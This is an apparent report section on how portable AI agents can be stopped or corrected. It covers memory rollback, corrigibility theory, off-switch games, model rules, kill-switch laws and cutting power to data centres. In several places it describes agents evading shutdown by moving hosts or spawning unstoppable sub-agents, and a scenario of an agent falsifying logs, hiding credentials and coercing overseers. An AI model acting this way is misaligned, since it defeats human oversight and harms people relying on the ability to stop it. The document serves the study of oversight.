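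A copy that uses a hosted model can run on a cheap computer that nobody notices, but the model provider can cut it off. Running a large model locally prevents this but takes much more computing power, so somebody has to buy, rent or break into expensive hardware. A copy that runs a small model locally avoids both constraints but will usually be less capable.

### Network access

The host, its internet provider or the administrator of a company network can disconnect a machine, and a single service can block the machine's internet address. Either may take only seconds once the right person acts. Blocking an address can fail, though, because the machine's address may change. Several people may also share one address, as Chan and colleagues note, so a block can shut out customers who have nothing to do with the agent.

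Disconnecting the machine also cuts off its other programs and the consultant's own access, so she can no longer inspect the assistant or send it a stop order. If the assistant's permission to run doesn't expire, it can keep unsent messages queued and send them when the connection returns. She should revoke the assistant's logins before anyone reconnects the machine.

Organisations often have little control over agents that employees run on their own computers, according to the OpenID Foundation. Some can't monitor what these agents do, and their network filters may no longer be able to inspect the traffic when a connection switches to a streaming format. Restricting an agent's network access is easier before the agent starts. Wactorz, for instance, can run model-written agents in a container that can reach only the system's message server.

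An agent without an internet connection can't send email or make payments online, but it can still act on anything it can access locally. For example, an assistant running on a local model could keep deleting files on a disconnected laptop until someone at the laptop stopped it.

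## Correcting an agent instead of ending it

Ending the consultant's assistant over one false note about a client's bank details would also end everything it does well. She could instead delete the note and keep the assistant. A correction changes what an agent will do in future. The four main kinds each need access to something different, and the agent's next move to another host can undo some of them.

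| Correction | Access needed | Does it survive the next move? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the code or instructions | Write access to the copy that new hosts install | Yes, if made in that copy; an edit on the current host may be lost |
| Repair or delete a memory | Write access to the agent's official memory | Yes, unless someone restores an older checkpoint |
| Replace the model | The agent's model settings and an account with a provider | Only if the new host uses the same settings |
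| Narrow the permissions | Control of the service or host that grants them | Yes, if an outside service enforces them; a host's own rules may stay behind |

A rule that protects an agent can also undo a correction to its code. When an agent leaves a Wactorz node, main ignores the node's version of the agent's program. If an honest administrator has fixed a bug in that version without reporting the fix to main, the agent loses it.

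Memory is harder to correct because several parties contribute to it. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) lists the agent itself, its user, other agents, and organisations that publish rules for their agents. The paper calls for memory systems to define who may create, approve, edit, delete or expire each entry, and to decide whether a new entry should replace an old one, merge with it or go into quarantine. Without such rules, the assistant could reread the fraudster's email tomorrow and save the same bank details again. One event can also produce several memories. The email may have led the assistant to save both the account number and a habit of paying this client without asking, and deleting the account number would leave the habit in place. A record of each memory's source would help the consultant find both.

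A replacement model may not stay in place when the agent moves. Zhao and Zhao treat the model as part of the agent's surroundings, so a new host may connect the agent to a different one. If the consultant changed models because the old one was too easy to deceive, she has to check the setting after every move. Wactorz avoids this problem for trained models such as people detectors. When main places an agent on a node, it sets the exact version of each model the agent needs, so the agent uses the same version after a restart or a move. Wactorz can also test a replacement by giving it the same inputs as the current model without anyone acting on its output.

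Narrowing permissions is often the best first step, because the consultant can do it before she knows what went wrong. She can take a minute to revoke the assistant's permission to make payments, then spend the afternoon looking for the false note. Meanwhile, the assistant still has the note and may send the wrong account number to her bookkeeper.

### How a deleted memory comes back

Suppose the assistant's backup on Monday night is version 50. On Tuesday the assistant saves a note containing the false bank details, so the note is in Tuesday's backup (version 51) and Wednesday's (version 52). On Thursday morning the consultant deletes the note and saves version 53 on the server. When the server's disk fails that afternoon, she restores Wednesday's backup on her laptop, and the note comes back with it.

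Checks for tampering won't catch this, because version 52 is a genuine checkpoint with a valid signature. A fencing epoch won't help either, because it determines which instance may act, and she has chosen the restored assistant. She would give it a new epoch number, and her payment service would accept its payments to the fraudster.

To prevent this, she could set a minimum accepted version. After deleting the note, she records the number 53 somewhere other than the server, and every host has to check that a checkpoint's version is at least that number before starting the assistant. Version 52 then fails the check. She can't keep the minimum inside the checkpoints, because an old checkpoint would bring back an old minimum. A dishonest host could still skip the check.

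The number alone is not quite enough. If someone starts a forgotten copy of version 52 on another machine, that copy will call its next checkpoint version 53, and the false note will still be in it. The host therefore needs to check the checkpoint's ancestry as well, and accept only the approved version 53 or something that developed from it. Zhao and Zhao's definition of an ordinary move uses ancestry in this way. Between times t and t+1, they require

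v_I(t+1) = v_I(t), v_M(t) ≼ v_M(t+1), v_B(t+1) = v_B(t)

where v_I, v_M and v_B are the versions of the identity record, the memory and the code. The symbol ≼ means that the later memory continues the earlier one through a history that an inspector can follow. New experience can extend the memory during a move, but a memory repair needs separate authorisation.

A minimum version makes the agent harder to recover. In the example, the disk failure destroyed the only copy of version 53. Hosts would now refuse every backup she has, even Monday's, which never contained the false note. If she had copied version 53 to a second machine before raising the minimum, she would have lost only a few hours of work.

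She can still use an older backup if she kept a list of her deletions somewhere safe. She opens version 52 without starting the assistant, deletes the note again and approves the result as version 54. She has to approve it as a deliberate exception because it is based on version 52, not version 53. This takes more work than restoring a backup, and it works only if the list includes everything the assistant derived from the false note.

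### The same memory under a new model

When the consultant replaces the model, the new one has to work from notes the old one wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested this with 48 artificial histories and 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from its training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turned the histories into memory, then answered questions from its own memory and from the other's.

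They compared several kinds of memory. In one, the model wrote notes in its own words, up to a size limit. In another, it filled in records with a fixed form, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. As a control, the models answered with access to the complete history. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Memory | Read by Llama | Read by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written by Llama | 37.6 | 33.9 |
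| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Fixed records written by Llama | 84.6 | 98.8 |
| Fixed records written by Qwen | 84.5 | 98.8 |
| Complete history | 71.2 | 91.1 |

An operator who switched from Llama to Qwen and kept the old notes would get 33.9 per cent, 13.3 points less than Qwen gets with its own notes. Llama does 9.9 points better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so an operator switching the other way would benefit from keeping them. The average of the two effects is close to zero, so it hides both.

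These results give little support to the idea that a new model misreads its predecessor's notes. Scores depended on which model had written the notes and were similar whichever model read them. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes preserved 85.6 per cent of the evidence needed for the answers, compared with 64.5 per cent for Llama's. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80 per cent of the notes' shortfall to information lost during writing. A limited attempt to rewrite the notes in the new model's style recovered none of the shortfall.

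The fixed records lost almost nothing in either direction. But this is close to a best case, because Goyal and Ray designed the form around the kinds of event in their histories. The consultant could use fixed records for bank details and deadlines, but probably not for the reasons a client is unhappy.

A change to the search system can also hide a memory. Many agents find relevant memories with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers for comparison. When Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model and reprocessed every passage, accuracy rose from 42.6 to 54.5 per cent. When they reprocessed only half, it rose only to 47.5 per cent, and the software reported no error. After a partial upgrade, the assistant could fail to find a corrected bank account that is in its memory.

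Goyal and Ray then tried to repair the inherited notes, aiming for 90 per cent of the accuracy the new model would have had with its own notes. They reached this target in none of the 48 cases when they used the old notes alone. With the original history, Qwen succeeded in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama succeeded in none because it reached its output limit before finishing.

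That is a good reason to keep the original history, but the consultant's history includes the fraudster's email. A model that rebuilds the memory from that history may write the false note again. She would have to apply her list of deletions to the history too, or at least mark the email as fraudulent.

The study measured whether models could recall facts, not how they acted on them. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, corrupted memory misled some models far more often than others, which suggests that a change of model could affect actions more than recall. After changing the model, the consultant should therefore test the assistant on sample invoices before letting it pay real ones, even if it can recite every client's details.

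### A repair that changed the task

Some systems correct their agents without waiting for a person. When an agent in Wactorz keeps producing errors, the system sends the agent's program and the error report to a language model, which rewrites the program while the agent keeps its state.

Kasnesis and colleagues write that a repair "restores liveness, not intent", and the recorded demonstration illustrates this. To show how the system copes with an error, the user asked for an agent that counts the people a camera sees and divides the total by zero once it reaches 10. At 10 the program failed three times in four seconds, and the language model rewrote it. The count went on to 11 and 12 without a reset, but the new program no longer did the division.

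Nobody needed that division, but suppose the consultant's assistant checks each invoice against a spending limit, and the check fails whenever an invoice is in euros. Removing the check would stop the errors, but the assistant would then pay invoices of any size. Someone watching only whether the program was running would think the repair had succeeded.

Wactorz saves the repaired program and uses it for later restarts, so a bad repair can outlast a good one that an administrator makes on a node. The operator can read the new program and judge whether it still does the job, but only after it has started running. By contrast, an agent that needs a software package not on an approved list has to wait for the operator's permission. A similar delay would make sense for any repair that removes a check or changes what an agent may spend.

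### Agents that accept correction

The consultant's deletion lasts only if the assistant leaves it alone. An assistant that can edit its own memory could put the note back, or save a copy elsewhere before she deletes it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They set out four minimum conditions:

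1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it creates new systems or changes itself. Any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

An agent could meet the first three conditions and still be hard to stop. If it shuts down when asked but has already started a sub-agent with no stop function, the sub-agent will continue the work.

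The main objection is that nobody knew how to build an agent that meets all four. Soares and colleagues studied agents that choose whatever action has the highest expected score. Such an agent normally has a reason to avoid being stopped, since it can score more by continuing. One proposed remedy, utility indifference, adjusts the score after a stop so that the agent expects the same either way. If U_N is the score for normal work and U_S the score for shutting down properly, the agent receives U_N when nobody presses the stop button and U_S + f when somebody does. For an action a, the adjustment is

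f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

where E means the expected value.

This removes the agent's reason to spend resources on keeping the button unpressed, but it fails the fourth condition. Suppose an agent is creating a sub-agent, and adding a stop function takes a little extra time, so normal work scores 99 with the function and 100 without it. If somebody presses the button, shutting down scores 0 with the function and −1,000 without it, because the sub-agent keeps running. The adjustment is 99 − 0 = 99 with the function and 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 without it. After a stop, the agent therefore ends up with 99 if it added the function and 100 if it didn't. It does better by leaving the function out, however bad the consequences of an incomplete shutdown.

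Telling the agent to preserve its stop function above all else creates another problem, because it might spend all its resources repeatedly checking that it can still be stopped. Later researchers have proved that some model agents meet versions of these conditions, but only under restrictive assumptions. Language models don't have a written score like U_N, so the calculation doesn't apply to them directly. The fourth condition still applies because they can start sub-agents.

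The conditions also don't specify how a portable agent can tell who its programmers are. If it accepts corrections from anyone who controls its files, it will accept them from someone who has stolen those files.

### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent an incentive to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

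Suppose the consultant's assistant is considering cancelling a subscription that looks unused. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that cancelling would benefit her by $10 and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost her $10. Cancelling without asking is worth $2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth nothing. If she always knows the right answer, asking first is worth $6 on average (0.6 × 10), because she will allow the cancellation when it helps and block it when it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a person, asking first is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could either help or harm.

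Asking is still worth $3 if the consultant gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, but if she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, the assistant does better by not asking. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure the cancellation is good will ask only if she is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Not asking is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

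*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance. An agent that is too certain has less reason to let an unreliable person stop it, but one that is too uncertain waits for permission so often that it is little use.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises the most serious objection by showing that a programming error can remove the incentive to obey. If an error makes the assistant completely sure that the cancellation is good, it will take the consultant's refusal only as evidence that she has made a mistake. The incentive can therefore fail when the assistant is confidently wrong, which is when she most needs to stop it.

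Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had other sources, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to continue.

### When the agent decides whether to move

An agent that can move can also avoid correction by leaving its off switch working and going to a host where nobody will use it. In the game's terms, this is another way of bypassing the person. If an agent left the consultant's server just before she deleted the false note, it would also take the note with it.

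An agent may also move for innocent reasons, such as when its server is about to close for maintenance or it needs a faster processor. The records of the move could look the same whether or not the reason is innocent, so judging the agent's motive is a poor way to decide whether to allow the move.

A better rule is that the agent may propose a move but must wait for approval, and that no move can begin while a stop or correction is pending. Some designs described earlier include parts of this rule. Baumann and Rothermel's hosts held an agent in place while they waited for a decision on its permission to run, and FIPA's management system decided when an arriving agent could start. With Letta, connecting a computer in effect approves it for any later move.

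Where the agent chooses to move also affects who can correct it later. A host may keep no logs, or belong to a company that doesn't answer complaints. If the agent starts a new instance and leaves the old one running, the fourth condition for corrigibility requires that the consultant still be able to stop both.

### Developers' rules for their models

Developers now publish rules about this for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model from pursuing self-preservation, evading shutdown, or gathering computing power, data or credentials as goals of its own. The model also may not acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself without explicit authorisation. An agent that copied itself to another machine on its own initiative would probably break several of these rules, since the copy would need a computer and credentials.

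The same document requires every task to have an agreed scope with a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. Sub-agents, and any sub-agents they create, must work within the same scope and obey requests to stop. This rule for sub-agents is close to the fourth condition of Soares and colleagues. The timer resembles Baumann's time to live, but it relies on the model to stop itself, while Baumann relied on the host to end the agent.

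OpenAI published a revised version of the document on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version adds a principle that models should cooperate when humans monitor, correct or stop them, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it also explains how memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

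In its summary, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic asks its models not to undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI during the current phase of development. The full document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to models that have harmful values (which may be subtle), know too little about themselves or their situation, or lack the wisdom to act well. A model might not notice a subtle flaw in itself, so people have good reason to keep the power to correct the model.

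These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target and explains why models fall short. Training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A long-running agent that has just arrived on an unfamiliar host with months of its own notes could well be in a situation its model's training did not cover.

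The rules also apply to a company's models, not to the agents people build with them. When Zhao and Zhao's agent switched from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's, its memory and identity record stayed the same, but whether it accepted correction now depended on a different company's training. The consultant could add a rule about accepting corrections to the assistant's instructions, which travel with it. But a new model might follow that rule less reliably, and any host that can edit the instructions can delete it.

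## Who may order a stop and who must carry it out

A duty to stop an agent has to come from a law, a court or a contract. Training and instructions can make the agent more likely to stop, but they don't oblige anyone to stop it. The company hosting an agent is usually best placed to halt it, but laws about stopping AI systems mostly put the duties on other parties.

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes. The consultant is a deployer because she uses her assistant for work. Running the server does not by itself make the rental company a provider or a deployer.

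| Party | Role in the AI Act | What it can stop | Who can instruct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Its model's replies | The European Commission, courts |
| Operator | Deployer, and also provider if it built the system | The agent, if the host cooperates | Regulators, courts |
| Host | None merely for hosting | Anything on its own machines | The operator under their contract, courts |
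| User | Deployer if she uses the agent for work under her own authority | Her own use, and the accounts she lent the agent | Regulators and courts, if she is a deployer |

The commentator Alex Goryachev points out that a company running agents on someone else's model can shut down only its own part of the arrangement. He advises settling who will stop the rest before signing the contract.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

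Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems built into regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

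An assistant that answers email and pays invoices is probably not high-risk, but it would become so if the consultant had it rank job applicants for a client. Under Article 25, this change of purpose would make her the provider of a high-risk system, and so responsible for the stop button. The European Union amended that article in 2026 to specify what the original provider must then give her, including technical documentation, warnings about known failures and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to give her any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

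The amended article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company whose services form part of it, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs. If the rental company's hosting counts as such a service, the consultant could use the agreement to secure a way to stop the assistant. Those who publish free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, unless the tools are general-purpose models.

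Article 14 requires a stop for "the system" but does not specify whether that includes a replica on another host. If a stop button ended one process but left a replica ranking applicants, the system would still be running, so the better reading covers every instance that the provider's own design creates. Applying the article to a stolen copy would be harder. A portable agent's "safe state" also needs defining. If the assistant stops after rejecting half the applicants, someone has to make sure those rejections are not sent automatically the next morning.

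Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the training and authority to do it. If it has reason to think that using the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the national regulator and suspend use. It must also keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, so an operator that moves an agent should copy the logs before giving up the old server. Suspending use is not the same as shutting down the agent, since the consultant could stop giving her assistant work while its scheduled tasks continued.

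None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet in December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26.

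The rules for developers of general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Withdrawing a model would not stop the consultant's assistant, which could switch to another company's model.

### Reporting an incident and stopping an agent

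California's and New York's laws on the most powerful AI models focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident.

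Neither reporting rule requires the developer to stop the agent. A copy of an agent that makes 1,000 requests an hour can make 72,000 before New York's 72-hour deadline and 360,000 before California's 15-day deadline. A developer could report on time while the agent was still running, and one that stopped the agent within a minute would still break the law if it never reported it. Someone other than the officials who receive the reports has to stop the agent, though the reports can help those officials recognise a pattern across several companies.

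The definition of an incident also excludes most of what could go wrong with the consultant's assistant. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An assistant that copied itself to another server and sent false invoices would probably meet none of these tests. Even if it met one, the model's developer would have to report it, not the consultant or the rental company.

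The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create a federal power to order a stop. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order companies to take emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors. DW reported that the sponsors want the department to have clear authority over private companies in incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

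McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, describes two further bills from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act is another proposal to keep people in control of complex systems. These were still proposals when McEachran wrote in October. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

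### Cutting the power

If nobody can stop an agent through software, officials might try to cut off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law.

They treat a power cut as the last of six responses:

| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
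| Disconnect the agent or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has logins that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, can't be found or has been compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data-centre companies | Many companies must act, and one missed connection is enough |
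| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Their scenario involves a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable hardware. They chose a moderate danger because officials might disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the model's developer no way to control the agent or its hardware.

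Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what to revoke. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent supplies falsified logs.

The developer can't shut down the adapted agent, and revoking known credentials would leave others active. The data centre's operator could still switch off the machines, but if it refused, the realistic remedy would be a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable agent could deliberately cause such failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

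Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) identifies five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. The obstacles include the difficulty of physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about which institutions have the authority to act. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own power. According to the article, grid rules also make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site.

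Existing emergency powers mostly serve to keep electricity flowing. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, describes section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections of power plants or transmission lines in a war or emergency. The section also covers generating and delivering electricity but has no provision for disconnecting a customer, so officials would need a new interpretation to use it against a data centre.

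In May 2026 the energy secretary used the same section to deal with possible blackouts. Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* explains that the order allowed PJM, a large US grid operator, to direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort. This relieves the grid but keeps the computers on, so to stop an agent by cutting its power, someone would have to shut down the generators too.

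Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act is an example. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, an order to the model's developer would achieve nothing, because the developer has no control over the agent. The order would have to go to the data centre's operator and cover the centre's generators.

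Their analysis applies only to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can move before anyone detects it and issues an order. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so suitable sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice. Shutting down a data centre would also be far out of proportion for the consultant's assistant, which needs only a small server.

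### Stop functions that companies offer

Companies have begun to sell stop functions without waiting for new laws. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, offers one called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This choice of scope would let the consultant stop one bad payment without shutting down everything else.

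The company says its stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This is credible for credentials that pass through MuleSoft's system, but the order would not stop a copy that used a login the system did not manage. To be a testable guarantee, the claim would also have to state a time limit and list the services that must be working.

OpenAI's revised procedure still relies on staff to pause activity after an alert, but the company says it wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Automatic shutdown would avoid the delay while people investigate, but false alarms would interrupt some harmless agents.

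In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. This resembles Baumann's time to live, except that the chip would enforce the limit, so a dishonest host could ignore it only by defeating the hardware. The think tank said existing versions would need better protection against tampering, and countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. The consultant's small server would not need a licensed chip, but the machines running her assistant's model probably would.

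Buyers will often struggle to find out what a product's stop function covers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent systems in six categories of information, including autonomy and control, and finds that most developers share little information about safety. Before choosing an assistant, the consultant should ask the vendor whether its stop function covers sub-agents, scheduled tasks and copies on other hosts.

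### Rights to take an agent elsewhere

European law also gives people rights to move their data, which can help a portable agent leave a host. If the consultant wants to transfer her assistant from one vendor's cloud service to a competitor's, she might rely on Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or on the switching rules in the EU Data Act, which have applied since September 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* noted that proposals to amend both laws were still under negotiation after the AI amendments took effect.

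Article 20 of the GDPR has several conditions, and the assistant's files meet them to different degrees:

- **The data must concern the person asking.** Her address and working hours qualify. A note that a client is short of money concerns the client, so she can't claim it as information about herself.
- **She must have provided it.** Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 include data a service records while she uses it, such as a log of payments she approved. They exclude conclusions the service draws from such data. A note that she "tends to charge too little" would be personal data, but not data she provided.
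- **The vendor must process it automatically, on the basis of her consent or a contract with her.** A paid assistant will usually meet this condition for her own account.
- **The transfer must not harm other people's rights.** This could limit the transfer of messages that contain clients' confidential information.

Her instructions to the assistant qualify only if they contain information about her. A model the vendor fine-tuned on her corrections is not data she provided, even if it learned her preferences from them. Article 20 therefore gives her much of the data behind the assistant's memory, but often not what the assistant derived from that data.

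The Data Act covers more of the assistant because it is not limited to personal data. It applies to cloud services and defines exportable data as the input and output data, including metadata, that a customer's use generates directly or indirectly. This includes her instructions as input and the assistant's notes about her clients as output. The definition excludes anything protected by the intellectual property rights or trade secrets of the vendor or someone else. Customers can also move "digital assets", such as applications they have a right to use independently of their contract with the vendor.

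| Part of the assistant | GDPR Article 20 | Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Facts she told it about herself | Yes | Yes |
| Notes about her clients | Mostly no | Yes |
| Conclusions it drew about her | No | Probably |
| Instructions she wrote | Only information about her | Yes |
| The vendor's hidden instructions | No | No, if they are trade secrets |
| Scripts the assistant wrote for its own use | Mostly no | Probably, as output |
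| Behaviour learned in the vendor's fine-tuned model | No | Probably not |

"Probably" marks where the wording is open to dispute. For instance, a vendor might argue that the assistant's scripts or encrypted model reasoning reveal how the vendor's service works.

These rights apply to data and do little to settle which instance may keep running. Article 20 does not require the old vendor to delete its copy, so the consultant must request deletion separately. The Data Act requires deletion, but not immediately. The contract can require up to two months' notice, and the switch can normally take up to 30 days. The customer must then have at least 30 more days to retrieve the data before the vendor erases it, so the old copy could exist for about four months after she gives notice. She should have the old instance stopped and its logins revoked when she moves, without waiting for the vendor to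 erase the files.

Neither law specifies what the vendor should do if a regulator has just ordered the assistant to stop. Apart from two articles, the amended AI Act does not affect the GDPR. A stop order under the AI Act would therefore not automatically cancel her right to her data, but this does not settle whether she should be free to restart a suspended agent elsewhere.

### One order in three countries

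A national data protection authority can also use the GDPR to stop an agent. Under Article 58, it can temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data, and this power already applies in December 2026.

Suppose the consultant lives in France and hires an assistant from an operator in California, which runs it on a server in Singapore. The assistant starts sending her clients' confidential files to strangers. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, orders everyone involved to stop the processing.

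1. **The user in France.** The order binds the consultant, and the CNIL can fine her if she ignores it. She stops using the assistant and revokes its access to her email. But the assistant may already have copied the files to the server, and she has no contract with the company that owns it.
2. **The operator in California.** The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The CNIL can fine the operator and pursue any money or property it has in Europe. It has no officers in California, though, and American courts do not generally enforce a foreign regulator's orders. An operator that wants to keep its European customers will probably comply, while one with no assets or future in Europe may not.
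3. **The host in Singapore.** If the operator complies, it can instruct the host to shut down the server under their contract. If it refuses, the CNIL can ask the host or Singapore's authorities for help, but it cannot send anyone to switch off the machine. The authorities there would need grounds under their own law.

In practice, France can compel a stop only against people and property that it or its EU partners can reach. Beyond that, the order depends on the operator's cooperation, then on a contract or another country's law. The host could end the process in seconds, but it is the last to receive a valid instruction and has the least information about whether the complaint is true.

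Californian law doesn't solve the problem. The operator uses another company's model, so it is not a frontier developer with a duty to report under SB 53, and a report would not stop the server anyway. The EU's high-risk rules won't solve it either when they take effect in 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the AI Act applies worldwide to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, but regulators may have no practical way to reach some of those companies. No concrete international agreements on such risks existed yet when the Council on Foreign Relations published *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*.

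The consultant can depend less on foreign authorities by arranging the stop in advance. Her contract with the operator could require the host to accept a stop order from her as well, and set a deadline for the operator to confirm it. From France, she can also revoke the assistant's access to her accounts, wherever the assistant is running. If it has already moved to a fourth country, the contract with the Singapore host will not bind the new host, and the CNIL will first have to identify that host.

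## Cases in which portability and shutdown conflict

Most of the stop orders discussed so far have been justified. But companies suspend accounts by mistake, and an operator may order a stop without knowing what the agent is in the middle of doing. Portability protects users from bad orders like these, but it also makes it easier for an agent to escape justified ones.

### The two positions

Supporters of portability worry about depending on one company. *Sovereign AI*, a Mozilla.ai blog post based on a conversation with its chief executive, John Dickerson, warns that anyone whose whole system relies on one lab's model is "one policy decision away from a serious problem". The lab could raise prices, withdraw the model or suspend the account without explanation. A government could also press the lab to drop a customer. The same worry applies to payments. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026),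 in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, see some value in payment systems built on blockchains (shared records that many independent computers maintain), because these can treat an agent's payments like anyone else's and are hard to censor.

The opposing position is that an agent should not move to a host where a stop order cannot reach it. In February 2026 a developer using the name Sigil described an agent that could earn money, improve itself and replicate. ForkLog reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI is bad for the world. An agent's mistakes go uncorrected for longer when it runs for longer without anyone checking it.

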